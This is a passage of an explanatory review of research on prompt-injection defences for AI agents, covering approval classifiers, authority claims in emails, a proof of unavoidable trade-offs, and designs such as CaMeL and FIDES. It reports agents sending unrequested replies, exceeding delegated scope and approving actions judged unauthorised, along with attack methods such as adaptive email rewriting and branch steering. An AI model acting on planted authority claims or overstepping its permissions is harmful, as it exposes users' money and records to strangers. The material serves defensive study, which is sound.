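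Claude Code's 54% is best compared with the April figure of 70.3%, since both exclude actions that skipped review. With only 24 actions, however, the difference may be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions twice more, the classifier approved 10 the first time and 16 the second. It also blocked 37% of permitted actions, not much less than the 46% of forbidden actions it blocked. The agent appears to have improved more than the classifier. Claude Sonnet 5.5 sent the classifier 24 forbidden actions, compared with 91 from Sonnet 4.6 in April, though the two studies labelled actions somewhat differently.

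Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier did not solve the problem. Only one of the 24 forbidden actions got through, but this was because Opus refused to answer any request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also wrongly blocked 134 of a separate set of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

Yang and colleagues found a more basic reason for the misses. Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, a limit the user does not mention. This finding contradicts Ji and colleagues' description of their key as a mechanical application of each prompt's limits. Many of the benchmark's false negatives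 are therefore failures to guess an unstated rule, which a careful human reviewer could not have guessed either but might have asked about.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and had each product judge the same actions again:

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
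|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The extra sentence helped the agents even more. When Yang and colleagues repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, no agent proposed a forbidden action in any of the 384 runs, and Claude Code finished 94% of its tasks correctly, up from 25%. These are best-case results, because the sentences came from the answer key and were complete. The researchers did not test partial or mistaken sentences, which busy users would often write.

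Some of Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. Its reviewer weighs how well the user has authorised an action against how risky the action is, so it can approve an action it has recognised as unauthorised. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations mostly mentioned that the effects were small or reversible.

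Other misses occur because the classifier does not see tool results. In a reconstructed check that Yang and colleagues ran with nine models, stating the scope did not help with job cancellations, because the command contained only a job's number, while the owner's name was in an earlier tool result. Without the tool results, the check missed 55% of forbidden cancellations under the original requests and 60% with the scope stated. With both the scope and the tool results, it missed 4%. But tool results can also contain a stranger's instructions, and Yang and colleagues did not test the check on results that did.

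Anthropic partly avoids this conflict by having ordinary software supply selected facts to the classifier. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, for example, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and reports the result. This works only for facts that the developers knew the classifier would need, which don't include a supplier's reasons for wanting payment.

The finance manager could state the scope herself by adding "don't pay anything or send any records" to her request. Auto mode's classifier is supposed to block whatever that sentence forbids, even if its other rules would allow it. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check to find the sentence, and Anthropic warns that the sentence can be lost when Claude Code compresses a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a written rule that blocks the action before the classifier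 checks it.

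## Emails that claim the user has agreed, and a proof about claims an agent cannot verify

Suppose the supplier's email adds that the finance manager has already agreed to the £1,200 payment. She may have agreed by telephone, or the supplier may be lying, and the agent can't tell which from the email. The email contains no command for a filter to detect, and the supplier is an approved payee. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect attacks to rely more on claims like this as models get better at resisting cruder attacks. They argue that no fixed policy can stop all such attacks without also blocking some honest requests.

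### Contextual integrity

The argument starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Nissenbaum (2019) summarises in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. Under this theory, sharing information respects privacy as long as it follows the norms of the setting. A patient keeps her privacy when she describes her symptoms to a doctor, but loses it if the doctor tells her employer about them.

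A complete norm specifies five parameters: sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle. The last is the condition under which the information may pass, such as the subject's consent or a judge's warrant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the parameters to any action an agent might take, so their "sender" is whoever made the request. For the supplier's request for order records, the parameters are:

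| Parameter | Value in the supplier's request | Something that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The supplier | A digital signature on the email |
| Receiver | The supplier's mailbox | The firm's list of contacts |
| Subject | The firm, and any customers named in the records | The records themselves |
| Information type | Last quarter's order records | A label on the file |
| Transmission principle | The manager's permission | Her own request, or her answer to a question |

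An attacker can supply a false value for any parameter that would make the action proper if it were true. Even when all five values are correct, the agent has to judge whether the action is legitimate. Nissenbaum judges norms by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. An attacker can misrepresent these too, for example by sending an email that exaggerates the harm a delay would cause.

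Contextual integrity explains why separating instructions from data isn't enough. "The manager has agreed" is a factual claim rather than an instruction, and an agent that ignored all such claims would also ignore true ones. But the theory only identifies the questions an agent must answer, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it is not a solution.

### Pairs of emails that differ in one clause

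To test current defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in only one clause. In one email, the clause claims that someone has authorised the recipient's assistant to act, or that a policy allows it. In the other, the clause makes a neutral request or remarks that a reply from the assistant would be acceptable. Both emails mention an assistant, so a classifier can't distinguish them by that word alone.

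They first gave all 8,400 emails to Meta's two Prompt Guard classifiers, and measured the result by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If A is a random email that claims authority, N a random neutral one and s the classifier's score, then

AUROC = P( s(A) > s(N) ) + ½ P( s(A) = s(N) )

A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The first Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and the second 0.59, so neither could reliably distinguish the two versions.

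The second classifier flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, according to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, so it was not built for what the test asked it to do. Meta dropped a wider category for injections because it was too broad to be useful. The classifier scored 0.998 in English on direct attempts to break a model's safety rules.

A better classifier of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because a claim of permission may be true. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can tell from the text of a command whether its source is authenticated. A classifier with a perfect score on these pairs would only have learned to recognise a type of clause, and would flag honest emails that contain it.

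### Replies that the user did not request

The second test measured how often an assistant sent a reply. The user's request either covered only reading, such as a summary of the inbox, or also authorised replies. The assistant should never send anything in the first case and should nearly always reply in the second. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Llama 3.3 70B and Meta's SecAlign model, which is the same model with training against injection. They sent replies at these rates:

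| User's request | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Reading only | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies authorised | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies authorised | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The claim of authority raised the rate of unrequested replies by only 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign, so most of these replies would probably have been sent without it. However, many of the neutral emails also invite the assistant to reply, and the test had no version in which none of the emails did. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) similarly found no effect from claims of authority in matched tests, although the agents often exceeded their permissions.

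SecAlign's result is surprising for a model trained to resist injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught it to ignore only text that looks like an injection. Another possible explanation is that the training made the model more likely to use its tools. *Meta-SecAlign* reports that the training cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9% and raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59.8% to 84.5%. The defence also relies on developers to put outside text in a separate input role, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't mention one when they describe their test.

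The assistant's standing instructions probably raised all of these rates. Its instructions were to send emails directly, without asking the user, whenever this was appropriate, and they listed ordinary communication norms among the criteria for appropriateness. Confirming receipt of a colleague's document could easily seem to qualify. An assistant instructed to ask when in doubt might have sent far fewer replies. The instructions don't explain the gap between the two models, though, since both had the same ones.

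Another test used 4,300 injections that people had written for an earlier public challenge. Neither model sent any email in response. The user had also asked for a warning about suspicious content, and Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections while SecAlign flagged 54.6%. A model that has learned to ignore hostile text may therefore also fail to report it, leaving a firm unaware that it is under attack.

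### Attacks revised after each failure

With the original emails, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unrequested reply in 0.67% of cases. That rate rose to 96.7% (145 of 150 scenarios) when a second copy of the model revised the emails after each failure. The emails that worked against Claude also worked, without further changes, 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

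The attacking model could write up to 45 emails per scenario, and it knew the assistant's instructions and received feedback on each attempt. A stranger who emails a company would have neither the instructions nor the feedback. But the first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so persistence accounts for only part of the result. As with text filters, a low success rate for fixed attacks poorly predicted how the agent would do against an attacker who adapts.

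The unauthorised action in these scenarios was usually a routine confirmation that the user hadn't requested. An agent might be more careful with payments, so these rates don't show how often it would make an unauthorised one.

### More history, fewer requests outside the permission

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also ran two tests in which nobody was trying to mislead the agent. The first had 300 scenarios involving email, code, project management and finance. In each, the user lets the assistant handle one kind of request from a particular colleague, who later asks for something else. For example, the user allows the assistant to produce standard reports for a colleague, who then asks it to approve an expense. The assistant should check with the user first.

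In half of the runs, the out-of-scope request came immediately after the user gave permission. In the other half, it came after one to ten requests that the permission did cover. The agents carried out the out-of-scope requests at these rates:

| Model | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

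After a history of routine requests, the agents still carried out 93% to 94% of permitted requests, so the history did not simply make them more reluctant to act. It seems to have helped them work out what the user had meant. The scenarios were designed to reveal the opposite effect, since the instructions for generating them describe a tendency for agents to extend their authority after repeatedly acting alone.

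Some of the remaining errors are debatable. In one scenario, the user says the assistant may "make or update tasks" when a colleague asks, and the colleague asks it to raise a task's priority. The answer key counts this as outside the permission, but many people would call it an update. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that history can also be a weakness, because someone who controls the early requests can influence what the agent later considers normal.

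### Two requests in one email

The second test had 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwards an outsider's email and makes two requests. One is to do an internal task that the user has delegated, such as updating a tracker. The other is to reply to the outsider, which the user hasn't approved. In one scenario, the reply would accept a term in a licensing contract. No label marks the outsider as external, so the agent has to infer this from the email address.

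Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the unauthorised reply in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added one sentence saying that external communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Zero in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but the improvement is still large for such a small change. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added the permitted scope to requests for coding agents.

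Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that the agents treated permission for one request as permission for the other. This is plausible, but they did not test the unauthorised request on its own. The agents might have sent the reply anyway, because the user had not yet said that outsiders were off limits.

### The proof

The paper's main text gives an informal argument that every autonomous agent faces a trade-off between doing too much and doing too little. An appendix turns it into a theorem. Consider two situations:

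- In w⁺, the manager really did agree to the payment by telephone, so paying is appropriate.
- In w⁻, she did not agree, and an attacker wrote the claim that she did.

Let O(w) be everything the assistant has available when it decides, including the manager's request, the conversation, its memory, and the results of its tool calls and any checks. The two situations are indistinguishable to the assistant if O(w⁺) = O(w⁻).

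A policy π gives the probability that the assistant takes an action a after each possible observation. Because the observations are equal, the probability must be equal too:

p = π(O(w⁺), a) = π(O(w⁻), a)

The assistant therefore carries out the attack in w⁻ with probability p, and blocks the legitimate payment in w⁺ with probability 1 − p. These always add up to

p + (1 − p) = 1

so at least one of them is ½ or more. If the assistant always makes the same decision on the same information, one of the two errors is certain.

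A more intelligent model has the same limit, because O already contains all the evidence it could reason about. Training can change p, but only by the same amount in both situations. Zhang and colleagues used essentially the same reasoning to show that nobody can reliably judge an approval record that omits the relevant facts.

### When acting is worth the risk

The theorem treats the two errors alike and leaves out how often each situation occurs. A firm has to consider both. Suppose a share q of the emails that look like this one are attacks. Let L be the loss from carrying out an attack and C the cost of blocking a legitimate request. The expected cost per email is

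q p L + (1 − q)(1 − p) C

This is a straight line in p, so the cheapest policy is to act always or never. Acting is cheaper when

q < C / (C + L)

If the firm pays the £1,200 to a fraudster, it loses the whole sum. If it fails to pay a genuine invoice on time, suppose the supplier charges a £30 late fee. Acting then makes sense only if q is below 30/1,230, or about 2.4%. With invented but plausible costs for two other actions, the limits are very different:

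| Action | Loss if the claim is false | Cost of blocking if it is true | Acting is cheaper if attacks are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt of an email | £2 | £5 | 71% |
| Pay the invoice | £1,200 | £30 | 2.4% |
| Send the order records | £20,000 | £5 | 0.025% |

An assistant could therefore reasonably accept a claim of permission when asked to confirm receipt of an email, but disregard the same claim when asked for the order records. But q can change. If attackers learn that the firm's assistant makes payments on the basis of emailed claims, they will send more such emails, and a policy that was sensible when q was 1% may soon be too risky.

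The assistant could also ask the manager. At q = 1%, always paying costs an average of £12 per email and never paying costs £29.70. If each question takes £1 of her time and she always answers correctly, asking costs £1. But the saving depends heavily on her attention. If she approved false claims as often as Anthropic's paid testers approved dangerous commands (86.4%), asking would cost £1 + 0.864 × £12 = £11.37, barely less than always paying.

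### Evidence that separates the two situations

The theorem applies only if an indistinguishable pair exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state in the appendix that they do not prove that one exists in every deployment. A reliable answer from the manager removes the pair, because O then includes a fact that differs between w⁺ and w⁻.

Other checks help the assistant tell apart only some of the situations that look the same to it. A digital signature can show that an email came from the supplier's account, which rules out an impostor, but it can't show whether the supplier is lying about the manager's agreement. To check that, the assistant needs evidence from the manager, such as a protected record of what she requested.

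*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) shows why such records need to survive. In its worked example, an auditor checks whether an agent's emails met a company policy. For one email, three separately written logs match and the server's log includes the user's approval, so the auditor can confirm that the email complied. For another, the agent's log records no approval and the company has lost the server's log for that hour. The user may still have approved the email, so the auditor cannot reach a verdict. An assistant that must decide whether to act needs the same evidence beforehand.

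Whether a pair exists also depends on the norm. Suppose the firm decides that the assistant may pay only what the manager has requested in her own messages to it. What she told the supplier by telephone then doesn't matter, and paying because of the email is wrong in both situations. There is therefore no pair, and the assistant can follow the rule perfectly. The rule is less convenient for the firm when she really did agree, but the assistant makes no error by not paying.

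The paired-email test used a norm much like this one. The right decision depended on the user's request, which the assistant could read, so the theorem does not explain why SecAlign replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority. A better model or clearer instructions could have prevented those replies.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a positive result of this kind. It compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks. One theorem shows that, over finite runs, every plan is relatively secure if the software permanently removes the tools an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof, which a computer has checked, assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model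 obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance.

The two results are compatible. Dongol's rule sets p to zero for the removed tools, so it prevents the attack but allows the other error. If the rule removed the payment tool, the finance manager's assistant could not pay an invoice after opening her mail, even if she had asked it to.

### Guards that lose the evidence they need

Software can also create indistinguishable pairs by discarding information. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied language models that approve or refuse an agent's actions based on a short note. The note said an action was authorised, and some versions marked this claim as unverified. Without the mark, approval of risky actions rose from 5% to 60% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5 14B.

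The mark can be lost by accident. When Hu passed marked notes through an ordinary summariser and a program that compresses an agent's memory, three models approved between 57% and 81% of the risky actions. Without the mark, a true claim and an unverified one may look identical to the model that has to decide.

Keeping the mark did not fully solve the problem. In the same test, Qwen2.5 14B refused all the risky actions when the mark was present, but also refused all 16 safe ones. The mark made it more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. When told to reject unverified claims, some models still approved risky actions and others refused legitimate ones. Hu recommends attaching a claim's status to it as structured data, so that the status cannot be lost in a summary. Most of the models he tested were small, and newer ones may handle the mark better.

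Some guards estimate how much outside text influenced an action, which doesn't show whether the user authorised it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines these guards. A user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice has authorised the transfer, even if the agent has to look up her account number. But in all 24 matched cases, an authorised action looked more like an attack when a value came from a tool instead of the user. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one.

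One such guard, AttriGuard, blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This result doesn't follow from the theorem, because the user had named Alice and a guard could have told the cases apart by comparing the recipient with the user's request. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a guard that checks whether a complete chain of harmless causes supports each action that changes something. It reports a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier defences on tasks where the right action depends on information the agent finds along the way. But if the only support for an action is a stranger's claim, someone still has to decide whether to believe it.

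### Whether agents will always fall for them

The title *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* goes further than the theorem, even with the word "may". An assistant that never acted on an email's claim of permission would have p = 0 and would not fall for any attack of this kind, but it would block some honest requests. The theorem shows that an assistant cannot avoid both errors in an indistinguishable pair, but it does not establish how common such pairs are. The abstract is more accurate than the title because it presents a choice between admitting attacks and blocking legitimate actions.

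The weaker conclusion still matters because these pairs are probably common in office work. People agree to things by telephone, in corridors and in meetings, and no record of this reaches their assistants. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that attackers can invent new contexts without limit, while each verification method covers only some of them. This is a reasonable expectation, but their formal version simply assumes that every available set of checks leaves at least one such pair.

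A firm can make that assumption false for particular actions. It makes few enough payments that it could require the manager to request each one herself, and an occasional £30 late fee for a delayed payment is tolerable. Correspondence is harder, because an assistant that confirmed every factual claim before replying to an email would save her very little time.

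## CaMeL: fixing the plan before untrusted text is read

An ordinary agent plans as it reads, so a single email can influence everything it does afterwards. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything except the user's request. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but these capabilities are tags on data, not the unforgeable references Hardy proposed.

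### Two models with separate jobs

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which suggested dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries data between them. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the controller stores the summary under a label and gives the privileged model only the label. The privileged model can then use the label to have the summary displayed without reading it.

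Willison made one exception, allowing the privileged model to receive an answer if software can confirm that it is one of a fixed set of categories. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and awkward to use.

"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, describes a gap in the two-model pattern. Suppose a user asks for a document to go to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document there. But the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, and anyone who can write in them may be able to make it return a different one. The agent would then follow the correct plan but send the document to a stranger. The two-model pattern protects the control flow (which steps run, and in what order) but not the data flow (the values that pass between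 them).

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the newer design covers both:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it in a form that the program specifies, such as an email address.
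4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the arguments with a written policy. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

No step in CaMeL relies on a model to recognise an attack, which is the main reason Willison is enthusiastic about it. The design can also improve privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so a small model on the user's own computer may be enough. The company that hosts the privileged model would then never receive the user's mail.

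### The supplier's email under CaMeL

If the finance manager asks for a summary of the day's invoices, the program might look like this:

```
emails = get_emails(day="today")
summary = quarantined_model("List the invoices", emails)
show(summary)
```

The supplier's email asks for £1,200 and last quarter's order records. The privileged model finished writing the program before the interpreter opened the email, and no line of the program pays anyone or sends anything. The payment cannot happen, even if the email claims that the manager has agreed. An intent check might also prevent the payment, but only by judging it correctly, which is unnecessary here because the program contains no payment.

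If a user asks the assistant to pay invoices, the program has to include a payment, and CaMeL's policies can check the tags that record where each payment detail came from. A policy could require the account number to come from the firm's list of suppliers, which would block payment to a criminal's account given in a forged invoice. The amount is harder to protect because it normally comes from the invoice. If a supplier bills £1,500 for goods worth £1,200, the amount has the same tags as it would on an honest bill, so checking them wouldn't reveal the overcharge.

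CaMeL does well with the order records. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to answer the supplier's questions, and the program uses the records to write the reply. The manager and the accountant may read the records, and the manager and the supplier may read the email. A reply based on both gets the readers they have in common:

{manager, accountant} ∩ {manager, supplier} = {manager}

The supplier is not in the result, so the interpreter stops the reply or asks the manager about it. An allowlist would let the reply through, because the supplier's address would be on it. The tags stay attached when a model rewords the records, but a text filter would have to recognise the records in their new wording.

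### Results on AgentDojo and other tests

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* sets out CaMeL's results on AgentDojo beside those of its own design. The completion rates appear to come from the runs under attack:

| Model | Banking | Office | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 963 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 of 963 |

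*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL was almost perfectly secure with both models, but its usefulness varied widely between them. The privileged model has to write a working program for data it has never seen, and some models are probably much better at this than others.

CaMeL completed fewer tasks in an outside test. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system, a competing design, completed 59. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

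The fullest comparison of agents with and without CaMeL is *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers. It covers five models in systems where a main agent delegates work to specialised agents, with no data policies. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Both conditions used the same tasks, so this is better evidence of CaMeL's effect on task completion than totals from separate papers. Each tool also needed a description of its output format, because the privileged model has to write the code that processes the output in advance.

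On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded.

The remaining 0.2% shows a limit on CaMeL's guarantee. In every successful attack, one agent included text it had treated as untrusted in its instructions to another agent, which treated those instructions as its own user's words. The system as a whole broke CaMeL's rules even though each agent followed them. An extended version keeps such text in a separate channel with its tags attached. No attack succeeded against this version, but task completion on the maintenance benchmark fell by another 3.2 points.

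CaMeL also uses more computing. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. This was the highest token use of the defences they compared.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025) also combines two models with labels on data, but its main model still plans one step at a time. FIDES gives each piece of data one label for secrecy and another for trustworthiness. If a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.

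If the main model needs information from the variable, it can query a quarantined model, whose answer FIDES can restrict to yes or no, or to an option from a fixed list. It can also read the text directly, but the whole conversation then counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks any later action with serious consequences.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and compared it with an ordinary agent under the same labels and policies. They discounted attacks that the benchmark had wrongly scored as successes:

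| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stop the attacks, whichever agent uses them. Hiding untrusted text in variables mainly lets the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block, although FIDES with checks still completes far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent.

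The zeros depend on accurate labels, and labelling was easy in this test because the researchers could mark a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A firm has no such list of attacks, so it would have to either mark more of its data as untrusted and complete fewer tasks, or risk missing something that an attacker can write to.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES had since become part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for GitHub's command-line coding agent. Google Cloud says that CaMeL partly inspired the model that reviews the actions of Chrome's browser agent, but Chrome's main model still reads web pages before it plans, so Chrome does not have CaMeL's guarantee.

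### Noninterference

Theorists have a precise standard for controls of this kind. Goguen and Meseguer introduced it in 1982 under the name noninterference. Let P(l, h) be everything that an outsider can observe when a program runs on public inputs l and secret inputs h. The program satisfies noninterference if

P(l, h₁) = P(l, h₂) for all l, h₁ and h₂

so changing the secrets never changes what the outsider observes. The same definition covers prompt injection if h is the stranger's text and P is the agent's consequential actions. It then requires that nothing a stranger writes can alter those actions. (A language model's output is partly random, so the two sides have to be equal as probability distributions.) This standard is too strict for many useful tasks. An assistant that settles invoices fails it, because the amount it pays depends on what the supplier wrote.

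Noninterference is also hard to enforce while a program runs. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a single run and halt it before it breaks a rule. Firewalls, ScopeGate and CaMeL's interpreter all work roughly this way. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule, such as "never pay more than £500", that each run keeps or breaks on its own, with any breach happening at a definite point. Noninterference is not a safety property because it compares a run with other runs that did not take place.

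Suppose an assistant reads the firm's order total and then answers a supplier's question. One version of its program always answers "yes", while another answers "yes" only if the total is above £10,000. If the total is £12,000, both versions read it and send the same word, but only the second reveals anything about the orders. A monitor that observes just those two events must allow both runs or stop both.

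Labels get around this by substituting a stricter rule, one that a single run can violate. The program must never send an outsider a value labeled as possibly depending on a secret. The interpreter can enforce this rule by checking the label when the program tries to send the value. The rule blocks the revealing answer because the program computed it from the order total. It would also block some harmless answers, such as the total multiplied by zero, which is the same whatever the total is.

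### Dependencies that the labels miss

The stricter rule guarantees noninterference only if the labels record every dependency, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL's labels miss some. If a program changes a variable only when a secret condition is true, then leaving it unchanged also reveals something about the condition. But CaMeL's interpreter updates the variable's label only when the change happens. Computer scientists have known of this problem since the 1970s. CaMeL also retries a failed program from outside the part that tracks labels, so repeated failures can reveal more than a single failure.

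Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that their extended version inherits the labelling problem, but it avoids the other problem because it does not retry. Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that its labels enforce a form of noninterference. The theorem does not cover what an outsider might learn from whether the program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs against an agent written in this language. The theorem does not rule this out, since it guarantees only that the agent cannot do what the labels and policies forbid.

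FIDES enforces a weaker guarantee, "explicit secrecy", which prevents a program from passing secret data directly to an outsider but does not cover what the outsider might infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues argue that under full noninterference, an agent that had read a secret could in practice do nothing that outsiders could observe. Explicit secrecy seems a reasonable compromise for an office assistant, where an outsider is more likely to obtain a whole file than to infer a single fact.

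### False values inside a permitted plan

Even perfect tracking does not make the data true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The plan runs as intended and breaks no policy, but the finance manager doesn't find out about her invoices. FIDES can reject any value from an untrusted source, but that rule would also stop the assistant from summarising outsiders' mail for someone else or paying the amount on an invoice.

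The problem gets worse when the plan has branches. A CaMeL program can take one action if a page shows a login form and another if it doesn't, so the page's content determines which branch runs. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call the misuse of this "branch steering". They adapted CaMeL to agents that work through a screen and mouse, where policies help little because a click could log the user in or delete her files, depending on its position.

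They respond by checking the quarantined model's report of the screen against the page's underlying code, or against a second model. They accept that any such check will be probabilistic, and they demonstrated attacks that can defeat each kind. CaMeL therefore guarantees which actions the plan contains, but the choice among them depends on models' judgement.

### Policies and approvals

CaMeL's designers acknowledge another drawback: users have to "codify and specify security policies and maintain them". Garby and colleagues also found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can write good policies, since he still finds Amazon's permission system confusing.

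Microsoft's researchers reply that most agents need only two general policies. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state them roughly as follows:

- An agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it.
- An agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

A tool that sends data out can be allowed to run if it satisfies either policy, because a user who asks for something to be sent presumably means it. This greatly reduces the policy writing, but somebody still has to label the firm's data and decide which tools are consequential.

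They also dispute the usual way of measuring the cost. An unprotected agent completes more tasks on a benchmark, but many real products ask the user to approve every consequential action. An agent with labels has to ask only when an action fails a policy check. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that different agents would need on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. Prudentia, their successor to FIDES, tells the main model about the policies so that it can plan around them:

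| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

This is a good argument for labels, but nobody approved anything in this test. The researchers assumed that a person would allow every action in a successful task and stop any that came from an attack, a much better record than Anthropic's paid testers had. Labels also don't prevent a model's own mistakes, so a firm may want some of the other approvals anyway.

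### Tasks whose next step depends on the text

A request such as "Deal with the supplier mail" is difficult to turn into a program, because the right steps depend on what the mail says. Costa and colleagues classify only about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as this kind, so the benchmark favours designs that plan in advance. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a result in which CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failures to its committing to a plan before reading any data. In some of these failures, an agent could not find the requested data and returned data for a different period or machine, and CaMeL continued the plan using that data.

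One remedy is a much longer plan. The computer-use programs of Foerster and colleagues average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan is fallbacks that never run. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unprotected models. A later design in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) completed 36 of 86 shared tasks, compared with 22 for the CaMeL version. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a logic for reasoning about the order of events, which software can use to check a plan before it runs.

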